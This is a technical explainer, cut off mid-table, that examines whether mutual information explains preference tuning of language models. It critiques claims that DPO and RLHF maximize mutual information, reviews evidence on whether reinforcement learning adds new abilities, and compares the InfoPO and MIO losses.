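# Can information theory characterize what preference tuning changes in a language model?

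## What does preference tuning do, and what does mutual information measure?

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible response. Preference tuning is a late stage of training that shifts these probabilities, using judgments of which of two or more responses to a prompt is better. Information theory is the mathematics of uncertainty and statistical dependence. Its standard measure of dependence is mutual information (MI), the amount by which knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another.

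Researchers relate preference tuning to mutual information in ways that sound incompatible. Some papers describe the tuning as maximizing mutual information, some as limiting it, and some as compressing the model's internal representations. To sort out these claims, we need a few definitions from both subjects, and preference tuning is the easier one to start with.

### How preference tuning works

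The best-known preference tuning method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes in three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations, which are example responses written by people, and usually keep a frozen copy of the result as the reference model. Next, annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to score the chosen response above the rejected one. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy (the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses given a prompt) so that its responses get high scores while the policy stays close to the reference model.

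*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that production teams rarely make just the single pass described above, and instead keep revising the preference data, reward models and evaluation prompts. A clean "before" and "after" is therefore easier to find in a research experiment than in a commercial product.

The reward model needs a rule that turns scores into predicted judgments. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

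P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores predict an even split of judgments. A one-point lead predicts that 73% of judgments will favor the higher-scoring response, and a three-point lead predicts 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed judgments as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the chosen ("winning") response and y_l is the rejected ("losing") one. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a given prompt doesn't change them.

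The Bradley–Terry model makes a strong assumption about people by giving each response a single score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the whole procedure statistically as inferring a hidden reward from preferences that are noisy and may differ between annotators. If two groups have opposite tastes, a single score can only average their preferences.

With a reward model in hand, the last stage of RLHF solves this problem:

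maximize, over policies π: the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π || π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected log-ratio between two distributions, which measures how far one departs from the other. The coefficient β sets how strongly departures from the reference model are penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

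The problem has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Fold the reward into the log-ratio, and the objective for each prompt becomes −β · KL(π || π_opt) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward.

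Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 80% and response B 20%, and the reward model scores B one point higher. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives B about 40%. With β = 0.5 it gives B 65%, and with β = 0.1 almost 100%. With β = 10, B rises only to 22%. Xiao, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *InfoPO*, state that as β goes to zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring response, and as β grows without bound, the optimal policy returns to the reference model. A response with zero probability under the reference model would stay at zero whatever its score, because the formula multiplies the reference probability.

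Computing Z(x) means summing over every possible response, which is hopelessly expensive. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by sampling responses and updating the policy, typically with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, avoids the sum. Solve the formula above for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

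Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the awkward term β log Z(x) cancels. Everything left is a probability that a language model can compute directly. Putting the policy under training in the place of the optimal one gives the DPO loss for a preference pair:

−log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ).

DPO replaces the separate reward model and reinforcement learning with a classification problem. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626 at β = 0.1, the default in the DPO experiments. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly for pairs that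 the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so halving both probabilities leaves it unchanged.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures the uncertainty in one random variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats; one bit is 0.693 nats. If a model can answer a question only with "yes" or "no" and the two are equally likely, the entropy of its answer is 1 bit. The entropy is 0.47 bits if the model answers "yes" nine times in ten, and zero if it always answers "yes".

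KL divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)).

Suppose the reference model outputs "yes" half the time and the tuned policy outputs it 90% of the time, and both otherwise output "no". The divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.74 bits. The RLHF penalty uses the first order, which averages over the policy's own responses.

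Mutual information concerns two variables that occur together. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (2018) explains it through a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who hears her message over an imperfect line. Before listening, Bob faces the full entropy of the message; afterwards some uncertainty remains; the difference is what he has learned. In symbols,

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = KL( p(x, y) || p(x) p(y) ).

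The second form measures how far the joint distribution is from the one the variables would have if they were independent. MI is symmetric, never negative, and zero only when the variables are independent.

Suppose half the responses in a dataset are labeled "chosen" and half "rejected", and some yes-or-no feature of the response, such as whether it cites a source, matches the label 90% of the time. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives the MI for a noisy bit like this as one bit minus the entropy of the error. With a 10% error rate, that is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. This matches the KL figure above because MI is the average divergence between the distribution of one variable once the other is known (here 90/10) and its distribution beforehand (50/50).

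MI also cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a label with two equally likely values shares at most one bit with any other variable, even a ten-page response or a vector of thousands of activations.

Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is the MI between X and Y once Z is known, averaged over the values of Z. It can differ sharply from unconditional MI. Suppose the prompt is "Is 7 prime?" or "Is 8 prime?" with equal probability, a coin flip decides whether the response is "yes" or "no", and the annotator marks correct answers as chosen. Across the whole dataset, each response is correct half the time, so the response alone has zero MI with the label. Given the prompt, the response determines the label, so the conditional MI is 1 bit. Tulsiani (2025) gives an example with the same structure in *Information and Coding Theory*, using two independent bits and a third that records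 whether they differ. Preference data contain many such cases, so a claim about responses and labels should state whether it holds the prompt fixed.

### What processing can and cannot do to information

The data processing inequality limits what any computation can achieve. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

The information that Y and Z jointly carry about X can be written in two ways. It equals I(X; Y), since Z adds nothing once Y is known. It also equals I(X; Z) plus a conditional MI, which cannot be negative. I(X; Z) therefore cannot exceed I(X; Y). For example, if the 90%-reliable bit passes through a second step that flips it 10% of the time, the error rate rises to 18% and the MI falls from 0.53 to 0.32 bits.

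Each layer of a language model computes its representation, a set of activation vectors, from the previous layer's representation. A later layer's full representation therefore cannot hold more information about the prompt than an earlier layer's. Training can change what the layers discard, but this limit still holds.

A second property follows from the first. Neither applying an invertible transformation nor undoing it can increase MI, so MI stays the same. Examples of such transformations are renaming the labels, rotating a vector and encrypting a text with a known key. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) lists this invariance and the data processing inequality as the two properties that matter most for deep networks.

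MI's invariance under invertible transformations simplifies proofs but makes MI a poor measure of how useful a representation is. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, using images of handwritten digits. They cut each image in half, ran the top and bottom halves through two networks, and trained the networks to maximize an estimate of the MI between the outputs. Because the networks were invertible, the true MI stayed constant throughout training. The estimate still rose, as did the accuracy of a linear classifier that identified the digit from the top half's representation. They then trained the same architecture to make the digit as hard as possible for a linear classifier to identify. Accuracy fell below the roughly 85% that such a classifier reaches on raw pixels, and the true MI was again unchanged.

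Mutual information counts all the information present in a representation, whether or not later computation can use it. In a language model, the next layer or the output step can extract only some of that information. To account for this limit, some researchers instead measure usable information, the part that a restricted decoder can extract. The decoder is commonly a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict some property from the model's representations. A probe may well do better on a late layer than on an early one. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the late layer can encode the same information in a form that is easier to extract.

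One more formula belongs here, because papers on compression rely on it. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, looked for a short code T for a signal X that keeps as much as possible of what X reveals about a target Y:

minimize I(X; T) − λ · I(T; Y).

*The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) calls the two parts the compression term and the relevance term. Most papers write the weight λ as β, but this β is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty. Researchers have long disputed whether ordinary training pushes neural networks toward such codes.

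### Which mutual information?

A phrase like "tuning maximizes mutual information" has a definite meaning only when the two variables are specified. Xiao and colleagues mean the response and its label ("chosen" or "rejected"), given the prompt. *Opening the Black Box* concerns the input and a layer's activations. Other pairs are possible, and the table uses X for the prompt or input, Y for the response, C for the preference label, T for a representation and G for a written principle meant to guide the model, such as "be concise".

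| Pair of variables | Quantity | What a high value would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Response and preference label | I(Y; C ∣ X) | Given the prompt, the response predicts whether the annotator chose it |
| Prompt and response | I(X; Y) | Different prompts lead to distinguishable responses |
| Principle and response | I(G; Y ∣ X) | A reader could guess from the response which principle applied |
| Input and representation | I(X; T) | The layer retains much of the detail of the text |
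| Representation and preference label | I(T; C) | The activations predict chosen or rejected |

These quantities can move in opposite directions. If a layer keeps only one bit about the text, whether the answer is good or bad, its representation has as much mutual information with the label as a binary label allows, but almost none with the input. A policy that gives every prompt the same refusal has zero mutual information between prompt and response, regardless of how annotators rate refusals. Two papers that measure different quantities can therefore both be right when one reports that tuning raises mutual information and the other reports that tuning lowers it.

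### Explaining or relabeling

An information-theoretic description of preference tuning can be mathematically correct and still add nothing to what we already know from the loss function. Four tests help distinguish an explanation of tuning from a new name for it.

The mutual information needs a definition that does not depend on the training loss. We should be able to specify the two variables, and the distribution that generates them, before choosing a training algorithm. "The information that DPO maximizes" is not an adequate definition if we can specify that information only by restating the DPO loss.

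MI also has to be measurable, but researchers can't evaluate its formula directly for long texts and large activation vectors. They usually compute a variational lower bound instead, a quantity that never exceeds the true MI. They tighten the bound by training a function, called the critic, to score how well two samples belong together. The bound can rise because the critic improved or because the MI increased. In the digit experiment, the estimate rose even though the true MI stayed constant.

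Prediction is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose a reward model's average loss on fresh pairs, shown in random order, falls from 0.69 to 0.50 nats. A lower bound on the MI between the pair and the annotator's verdict then rises from zero to 0.19 nats. But this bound is log 2 minus the loss, so it adds nothing to what the loss already shows. To do more, an information quantity would have to predict something the loss does not determine, such as which of two policies with equal loss will give more repetitive answers, or which will cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

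The last test is intervention. If we change the quantity and hold the rest as steady as possible, behavior should change in the predicted direction. Tschannen and colleagues ran this kind of test on their image networks, and the results were discouraging for MI. More powerful critics allow tighter bounds, but simple critics with looser bounds could produce better representations. When they trained different architectures to the same value of the bound, quality depended more on the architecture than on the estimator.

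The KL divergence from the reference model does fairly well by these standards. Its definition requires only two distributions, we can estimate it from the policy's samples, and we can change it by adjusting β. But policies with the same divergence can still differ in many ways, including how much reward they achieve. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and compared reward with KL divergence across 22 runs of several methods. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward, although the two methods optimize the same objective on paper.

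## Is DPO already a form of mutual information maximization?

The original derivation of DPO starts from the KL-penalized reward problem and doesn't mention mutual information (MI). Two papers derive the same loss from bounds on MI and conclude that DPO already maximizes MI. Xiao and colleagues use the MI between a response and its label, given the prompt. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun et al., 2025) uses the MI between the policy and an idealized model that writes chosen responses, and extends the claim to RLHF.

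Both derivations end at the correct loss, but this is only weak evidence that DPO maximizes mutual information, because many starting points lead to a logistic loss. We also need to know whether each step preserves the bound, and whether training changes the mutual information or only the estimate of it.

### From InfoNCE to DPO

Xiao and colleagues rely on InfoNCE, a variational bound from contrastive learning, the practice of training models to tell matching samples from mismatched ones. InfoNCE works like a guessing game. One response comes from the distribution of responses that carry a particular label, such as "chosen". Another K − 1 responses come from the marginal distribution, which covers all responses to the prompt whatever their labels. The critic f scores every response, and a softmax turns the scores into a guess about which one matches the label. If L is the average of minus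 the log-probability that the guess gives to the true match, then

I(Y; C | X) ≥ log K − L.

If labels are independent of responses, nothing distinguishes the match from the other candidates. No critic can do better on average than giving each candidate a probability of 1/K, so L is at least log K and the bound is at most zero. The more information a label carries about the response, the easier it is to pick out the match and the higher the bound can rise.

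To get to DPO, set K = 2, with the chosen response y_w as the match and the rejected response y_l as the only alternative. The loss is then

−log [ exp(f(y_w)) / (exp(f(y_w)) + exp(f(y_l))) ] = −log σ( f(y_w) − f(y_l) ).

Now choose the critic

f(y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Substituting it gives the DPO loss, term for term.

Like DPO's implicit reward, the critic that makes InfoNCE tightest is a log-ratio. Up to a constant, it equals log(p(y | c, x) / p(y | x)), which measures how much more likely a response is with the label c than without it. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy equals the distribution of chosen responses. On this reading, DPO trains the policy to produce the responses annotators choose by training it to distinguish them from the reference model's ordinary output. InfoNCE can also be replaced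 with another MI estimator, which is how Xiao and colleagues derive a new loss.

Xiao and colleagues leave the log K term out of their bound. Without it, the right-hand side is the log of a probability, which is never above zero. MI is never below zero, so the inequality as printed holds for any variables and any critic, which makes it uninformative. With the term restored and K = 2, the claim to test is that MI is at least log 2 minus the DPO loss.

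### Every classifier has this property

That version is true for a suitable choice of variables, but it has nothing to do with DPO in particular. Show the two responses in random order, and let S record which of them the annotator preferred. Before seeing the responses, S is a fair coin with entropy log 2. So

I(S; pair | X) = log 2 − H(S | pair, X).

Now take any model that predicts S with some probability. Its expected logistic loss is

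loss = H(S | pair, X) + average KL(true preference probability || predicted probability).

The KL term cannot be negative. Combining the two lines gives

I(S; pair | X) = log 2 − loss + average KL ≥ log 2 − loss.

This argument doesn't require a language model, a reference model or a log-ratio. A reward model satisfies the inequality, and so does a crude classifier that gives the longer response a higher probability of being preferred. If half of the mail is spam, a spam filter also satisfies it for the MI between an email and its label. If lowering a logistic loss counts as mutual information maximization, then so does training nearly any binary classifier.

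In ordinary DPO, developers collect the prompts, responses and verdicts before training starts, so their joint distribution is fixed, and so is the MI on the left side of the equation. Training lowers the loss by shrinking the KL term, which is the error in the predicted preference probabilities. DPO therefore maximizes a lower bound on the MI without changing the MI itself.

Even the correct statement applies only to the expected loss on fresh pairs. If annotators disagree often and the policy memorizes their verdicts on the training set, the training loss can fall toward zero. Log 2 minus that loss then approaches 0.69 nats, even if the responses carry little information about a new verdict.

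### Two answers and one unit of reward

If a prompt has two possible answers and the better one has a reward one unit higher, annotators prefer it with probability 0.731 under Bradley–Terry. The lowest achievable loss is the entropy of the annotator's verdict, 0.582 nats, and the mutual information between the pair and the verdict is 0.693 − 0.582 = 0.111 nats.

DPO reaches the best loss when β times the difference in log-ratios equals the reward gap of 1. The odds of the better answer must therefore rise by a factor of exp(1/β). If the reference model gives each answer a probability of one half, two common-looking settings of β lead to very different policies:

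| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| MI between pair and verdict | 0.111 nats | 0.111 nats |
| Best DPO loss | 0.582 nats | 0.582 nats |
| Factor by which the odds rise | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| Final probability of the better answer | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0.111 nats | 0.693 nats |

The MI and the loss are identical for both policies, even though one still gives the worse answer a quarter of the time and the other almost never does. The MI measures how predictable the annotators are, but not how far tuning should move the policy, which depends on β.

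MI can depend on the policy if the policy supplies the responses. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) takes the InfoPO reading as established and builds on it, using DPO to increase the MI between responses and preference feedback. Unlike ordinary DPO, this method samples both responses from the current policy, so the joint distribution does change during training.

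It changes in an awkward direction. Suppose that the policy gives the better answer with probability p. Two independent samples differ with probability 2p(1 − p). When they are the same, the verdict is a coin flip and carries no information. When they differ, it carries 0.111 nats. The MI is therefore

2p(1 − p) × 0.111 nats.

This comes to 0.055 nats at p = 0.5, 0.044 at p = 0.731, and about 0.00001 at p = 0.99995. The MI between a single response and its label cannot exceed the MI for the pair, so it also approaches zero as p approaches 1. An algorithm that maximized this quantity would keep the policy at p = 0.5, where the two answers are equally common. DPO raises p, so the MI falls toward zero as tuning succeeds. Real prompts have many acceptable answers, so a tuned policy does not have to settle on one. But if its answers become equally good, annotators cannot tell which is better,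 and the MI still falls to zero.

### Rejected responses are not marginal samples

InfoNCE requires negative samples drawn from the marginal distribution, independently of the label. Xiao and colleagues assume that rejected responses meet this condition and come from the reference model. But they also describe preference data as typically produced by sampling both responses from the reference model and having labelers decide which is preferred. Weak answers are therefore overrepresented among rejected responses, because each one lost a comparison. Each rejected response is also paired with the label it received, so (y_l, "rejected") is a sample from the joint distribution, just like (y_w, "chosen").

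This matters for the size of the bound. Suppose a prompt has very many possible responses, which annotators rank consistently from worst to best. A response at the 60th percentile beats a random rival 60% of the time, so seeing that response alone leaves its label uncertain. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 nats over all percentiles, so I(Y; C | X) is 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193 nats. But seeing both responses makes the label certain. A critic that scores responses in ranked order, with large enough gaps between scores, can push the DPO loss close to zero. Log 2 minus the loss then approaches 0.693 nats, more than three times the MI it is supposed to bound from below.

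So the bound that Xiao and colleagues need, with log 2 restored, fails for the variables they name. It holds for the mutual information between the whole pair and the verdict, but the classifier argument already proved this without InfoNCE.

The prediction that DPO with β = 1 reproduces the distribution of chosen responses fails for the same reason. In the two-answer example, if the reference model gives each answer half the time and we include pairs of identical answers, the better answer makes up 61.6% of chosen responses. If rejected responses were marginal samples, DPO with β = 1 would also give the better answer a probability of 61.6%. It actually gives it 73.1%, because DPO learns the reward gap directly from comparisons between two different answers.

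A lower bound on MI allows any critic, so it also gives no reason to prefer DPO's log-ratio. In the original derivation, the log-ratio comes from the KL penalty. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers an information-based reason that does not use an MI bound. If preference labels encode exactly the information that an update must add to turn the reference model into a target policy, DPO's log-ratio is the uniquely optimal form of reward for learning that target. This condition can be false for some data, so it is more informative than an inequality that every classifier satisfies.

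### The Donsker–Varadhan route

Lv and colleagues start from a different bound. For two random variables A and B, the Donsker–Varadhan formula is

I(A; B) = max over T of { average of T under the joint distribution − log(average of exp(T) under the product of the marginals) }.

Any particular critic T gives a lower bound. Lv and colleagues imagine that chosen responses come from a model π_chosen, an improved version of the reference model:

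π_chosen(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(α r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Rejected responses come from a degraded counterpart, π_rejection. The stated aim is to maximize the policy's mutual information with π_chosen while minimizing its mutual information with π_rejection.

The derivation then runs as follows. In the second term of the bound, add the average of exp(T) over rejected responses to the average over chosen ones. This makes the logarithm larger and the whole expression smaller, so it remains a lower bound. Next, estimate each average from a single response. The result is

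log [ exp(T(y_w)) / (exp(T(y_w)) + exp(T(y_l))) ] = log σ( T(y_w) − T(y_l) ).

Maximizing this expression is the same as training the reward model in RLHF if T is freely trainable, and the same as DPO if T is β log(π/π_ref). For the reinforcement learning stage, Lv and colleagues put a log-ratio critic into the original bound and move the logarithm inside the average. This turns the second term into a KL divergence and gives an average score minus KL(π || π_ref), which has the same form as the RLHF objective.

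This account is appealing because it covers reward modeling, reinforcement learning and DPO with one idea, that the policy moves toward a better version of the reference model and away from a worse one. The first part of that idea, movement toward the better version, is exactly right for RLHF. If α = 1/β, then π_chosen is the optimal policy of the KL-penalized problem, so maximizing the RLHF objective is the same as minimizing KL(π || π_chosen). But this equivalence involves the KL divergence between two models, not mutual information.

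### What is the mutual information between two models?

Mutual information is a property of random variables with a joint distribution. Two language models give only two separate distributions over responses, so calculating the mutual information between their responses also requires specifying how often each pair of responses occurs together.

In an appendix, Lv and colleagues define the joint distribution by drawing a prompt from the dataset and a response from π_chosen. The policy is not part of this distribution, and they note that it enters only as a marginal over the prompt. The best critic they derive is log(π_chosen/π_mix), where π_mix is an equal mixture of the chosen and rejected models. This critic does not contain the policy either, so training the policy cannot increase the quantity they define.

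A second problem with the construction is that its bound can never rise above zero, which makes it as uninformative as InfoNCE without log K. In the original bound, the product of marginals would have to pair the same prompts with responses from π_chosen. That is the joint distribution again, so MI is zero. In the version with rejected responses, the average of T over chosen responses never exceeds the log of the average of exp(T) over the same responses, and the rejected term only adds to what we subtract.

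A natural alternative is to define the joint distribution by drawing a prompt at random and letting both models answer it independently, so that their answers are related through the shared prompt. Maximizing MI can still fail to favor the policy that annotators want. Suppose that there are two equally likely prompts and π_chosen answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other. A policy that always agrees with π_chosen and a policy that always gives the opposite answer both have an MI of 1 bit with it, because MI does not change when we swap labels. The KL divergence from π_chosen does distinguish the two policies.

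The choice of critic is also a problem. Lv and colleagues define T as log(π/π_chosen) and show that it is proportional to the implicit reward, with a factor of (1 − αβ)/β. At α = 1/β, where π_chosen is the optimum of RLHF, that factor is zero, so the supposed reward model gives every response the same score at the policy that tuning aims for. This also follows from the definition, since the log-ratio of two identical models is zero everywhere.

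In the reinforcement learning stage, moving the logarithm inside the average makes the expression larger than the bound it replaces, so it is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. Lv and colleagues argue that the error is small while the policy stays close to the reference model, and they give this as a reason for PPO's clipping, which limits the size of each update. But PPO clips the ratio between the policy and its own recent version, so many small updates can still move the policy far from the reference model.

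### Does it follow that RLHF adds no new abilities?

Lv and colleagues also conclude from their framework that RLHF can amplify a base model's abilities but cannot create new ones. They define a model as able to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a probability above zero. Since π_chosen only reweights the reference model, a correct answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero under any reward.

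The argument is valid, but it needs only the closed-form solution of the KL-penalized problem, and no mutual information at all.

Its premise, however, almost never applies. Language models choose each token through a softmax, which never outputs exactly zero, so every finite response the generation rules permit has positive probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*. Under the definition that Lv and colleagues use, even an untrained network can answer every question. If it spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens, a particular 100-token proof has a probability of 10^−500. If that counts as a capacity, the corollary is true but useless. Some sampling settings set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero, but tuning can raise a token above the cutoff.

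Lv and colleagues present the corollary as a theoretical explanation for a finding by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Yue, Chen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces human preferences with an automatic check of the answer. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Tuned models scored higher at k = 1, but base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its tuned version at k = 128. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of grade-school questions, and found at least one valid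 solution from the base model for 24 of the 25 problems.

Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomical number of attempts, even uniformly random tokens would produce a correct solution, so they limit their claim to realistic budgets of hundreds or thousands of attempts. The corollary instead concerns probabilities of exactly zero, which no number of attempts can detect.

The reweighting formula also makes a prediction that contradicts the finding. Wu and colleagues prove that if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, exact reweighting cannot lower expected pass@k for any k. Take a problem that the base model solves in 1% of attempts, and multiply the odds of success by ten. The success rate rises to 9.2%, and the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts rises from 47% to 99.8%. If RLVR really produced the reweighted distribution, the base model would never pull ahead.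 (A learned reward model gives no such guarantee, since it may score a persuasive wrong answer above a correct one.)

In practice, tuned models do fail on some problems that their base models can solve. Wu and colleagues compared base and tuned models question by question, often allowing thousands of attempts at each. Out of 3,404 questions, one tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 48 that its base model had never solved, but failed 175 that the base model had solved. On a graph-coloring task, a closely related tuned model had 96% accuracy with a single attempt, compared with 12% for its base model, and both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

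The losses must come from how training approaches the optimum, or fails to approach it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that a basic policy gradient algorithm can lower the probability of optimal responses even with exact gradients and a base model that covers those responses well. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy improve has little effect until that probability has already fallen.

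Whether tuning adds abilities thus depends on small probabilities and how many attempts are allowed, and the evidence is mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before tuning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, although longer training also brought modest gains in reasoning. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found some expansion when a model had to use each search result to form the next query. With 64 attempts, the tuned agent solved 81 of 100 such problems and the base model solved 77. On mathematics without tools, both solved 84. The difference on the search problems is weak evidence because it reflects only five problems gained and one lost, and a problem that goes unsolved in 64 attempts may still have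 a success rate of more than 4%.

Theory supports a graded version of the corollary. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes a simplified model that is rewarded only for a fully correct response. If the base model produces the correct response with probability α, the number of reward checks needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. When the base model does no better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Checking each token as the model writes it removes this exponential growth, so the limit depends on the kind of feedback as well as on the base model.

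Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found a similar barrier in three small language models trained on synthetic tasks that combine simple skills. Some models had mastered every skill separately but never produced a complete solution during training, and reinforcement learning did not help them. After a modest amount of supervised practice at combining the skills, they began to produce complete solutions, and reinforcement learning improved them greatly. All of these models gave the correct solutions a nonzero probability from the start.

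## Do losses derived from mutual information work better, and is that the reason?

Reading DPO as MI maximization suggests that it could be improved by keeping the log-ratio critic and replacing the bound. Xiao and colleagues tried one replacement, and Lv and colleagues tried another. Both wanted to fix the same fault in DPO, and both report better scores, particularly in mathematics. But their losses also change how strongly each update pushes on chosen and rejected responses, and that change may explain the gains without reference to MI.

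### How DPO can make good answers rarer

The DPO loss falls by the same amount whether training doubles the chosen response's probability and halves the rejected one's, or halves the chosen response's probability and reduces the rejected one's to an eighth of its original value. In the second case both responses become less likely, and the probability they lose goes to responses that no annotator judged.

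The gradient shows how this can happen. Let u be the chosen response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and let v be the same ratio for the rejected response. Then

∇L = −β · d · (∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)), where d = σ(β log v − β log u).

The factor d applies to both responses, so DPO always pushes the two log-probabilities in opposite directions with equal weight. The effects can still be unequal, because both pushes act on the same network. Write g_w and g_l for the two gradients of the log-probabilities. A small training step changes log π(y_w | x) in proportion to

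‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l.

If g_w has length 1, g_l has length 3 and their dot product is 1.5, the chosen response's log-probability changes by −0.5 units and the rejected one's by −7.5. The margin grows by 7 units while both probabilities fall. The gradients are likely to overlap when the responses are similar, such as two solutions that differ in one step.

Xiao and colleagues explain the fault differently. They write ∇log π as ∇π/π and argue that the rejected response's gradient becomes extremely large as its probability approaches zero. But ∇π shrinks along with π, and in a softmax the derivative of a log-probability with respect to any logit stays between −1 and 1. An unlikely rejected response can still have a larger gradient than a likely chosen one, which is when the chosen response is at risk.

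Lv and colleagues reproduced the fault in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. When the rejected response started with a very low probability, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response. When both started with moderate probabilities, the chosen one's probability fell only slightly.

### Two replacement losses

InfoPO, the method of Xiao and colleagues, uses the NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. For a critic f, the MI is at least the average of f over matching pairs, minus the average of exp(f) over independent pairs, plus 1. Setting f = log(π/π_ref) and dropping constants gives

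L_InfoPO = −log π(y_w | x) + π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x).

Lv and colleagues call their method mutual information optimization (MIO). It replaces the KL divergence in the definition of MI with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that cannot grow without limit:

L_MIO = log(1 + 1/u) + ½ log(1 + u) + ½ log(1 + v).

The table gives the weight pushing the chosen response's log-probability up, then the weight pushing the rejected response's log-probability down. Throughout the table, the chosen response has the same probability as under the reference model.

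| Loss | At the start of training | Rejected response at 1% of its reference probability |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.039 and 0.039 |
| InfoPO | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.01 |
| MIO | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.005 |

The learning rate can rescale a whole row, so the ratio within each cell matters more than the size of the numbers. All three losses start with equal weights on the chosen and rejected responses. As the rejected response becomes rare, InfoPO and MIO lower its probability less strongly but continue to raise that of the chosen one.

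In the numerical example above, an InfoPO step changes the chosen response's log-probability by 1 − 1.5v units. The chosen response therefore loses probability at first, and starts to gain once the rejected response's probability falls below two thirds of its reference value. This is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' training curves for two models, in which the average likelihood of chosen responses still declined, but less than under DPO.

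MIO also limits how far the chosen response's probability can rise. The upward weight on that response reaches zero when u = 2, and beyond that point the loss lowers the probability. Lv and colleagues describe this as protection against overfitting.

### How large are the gains?

Both teams trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with responses graded by GPT-4. Xiao and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B and compared InfoPO with DPO and five variants. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K and percent win rates on AlpacaEval 2. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, and AlpacaEval 2 tests instruction following. CPO adds an ordinary likelihood term for the chosen response, and SimPO divides log-probabilities by response length.

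| Method | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.8 | 12.5 | 38.7 | 15.5 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 8.9 | 46.9 | 8.1 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 20.8 | 31.5 | 20.3 |
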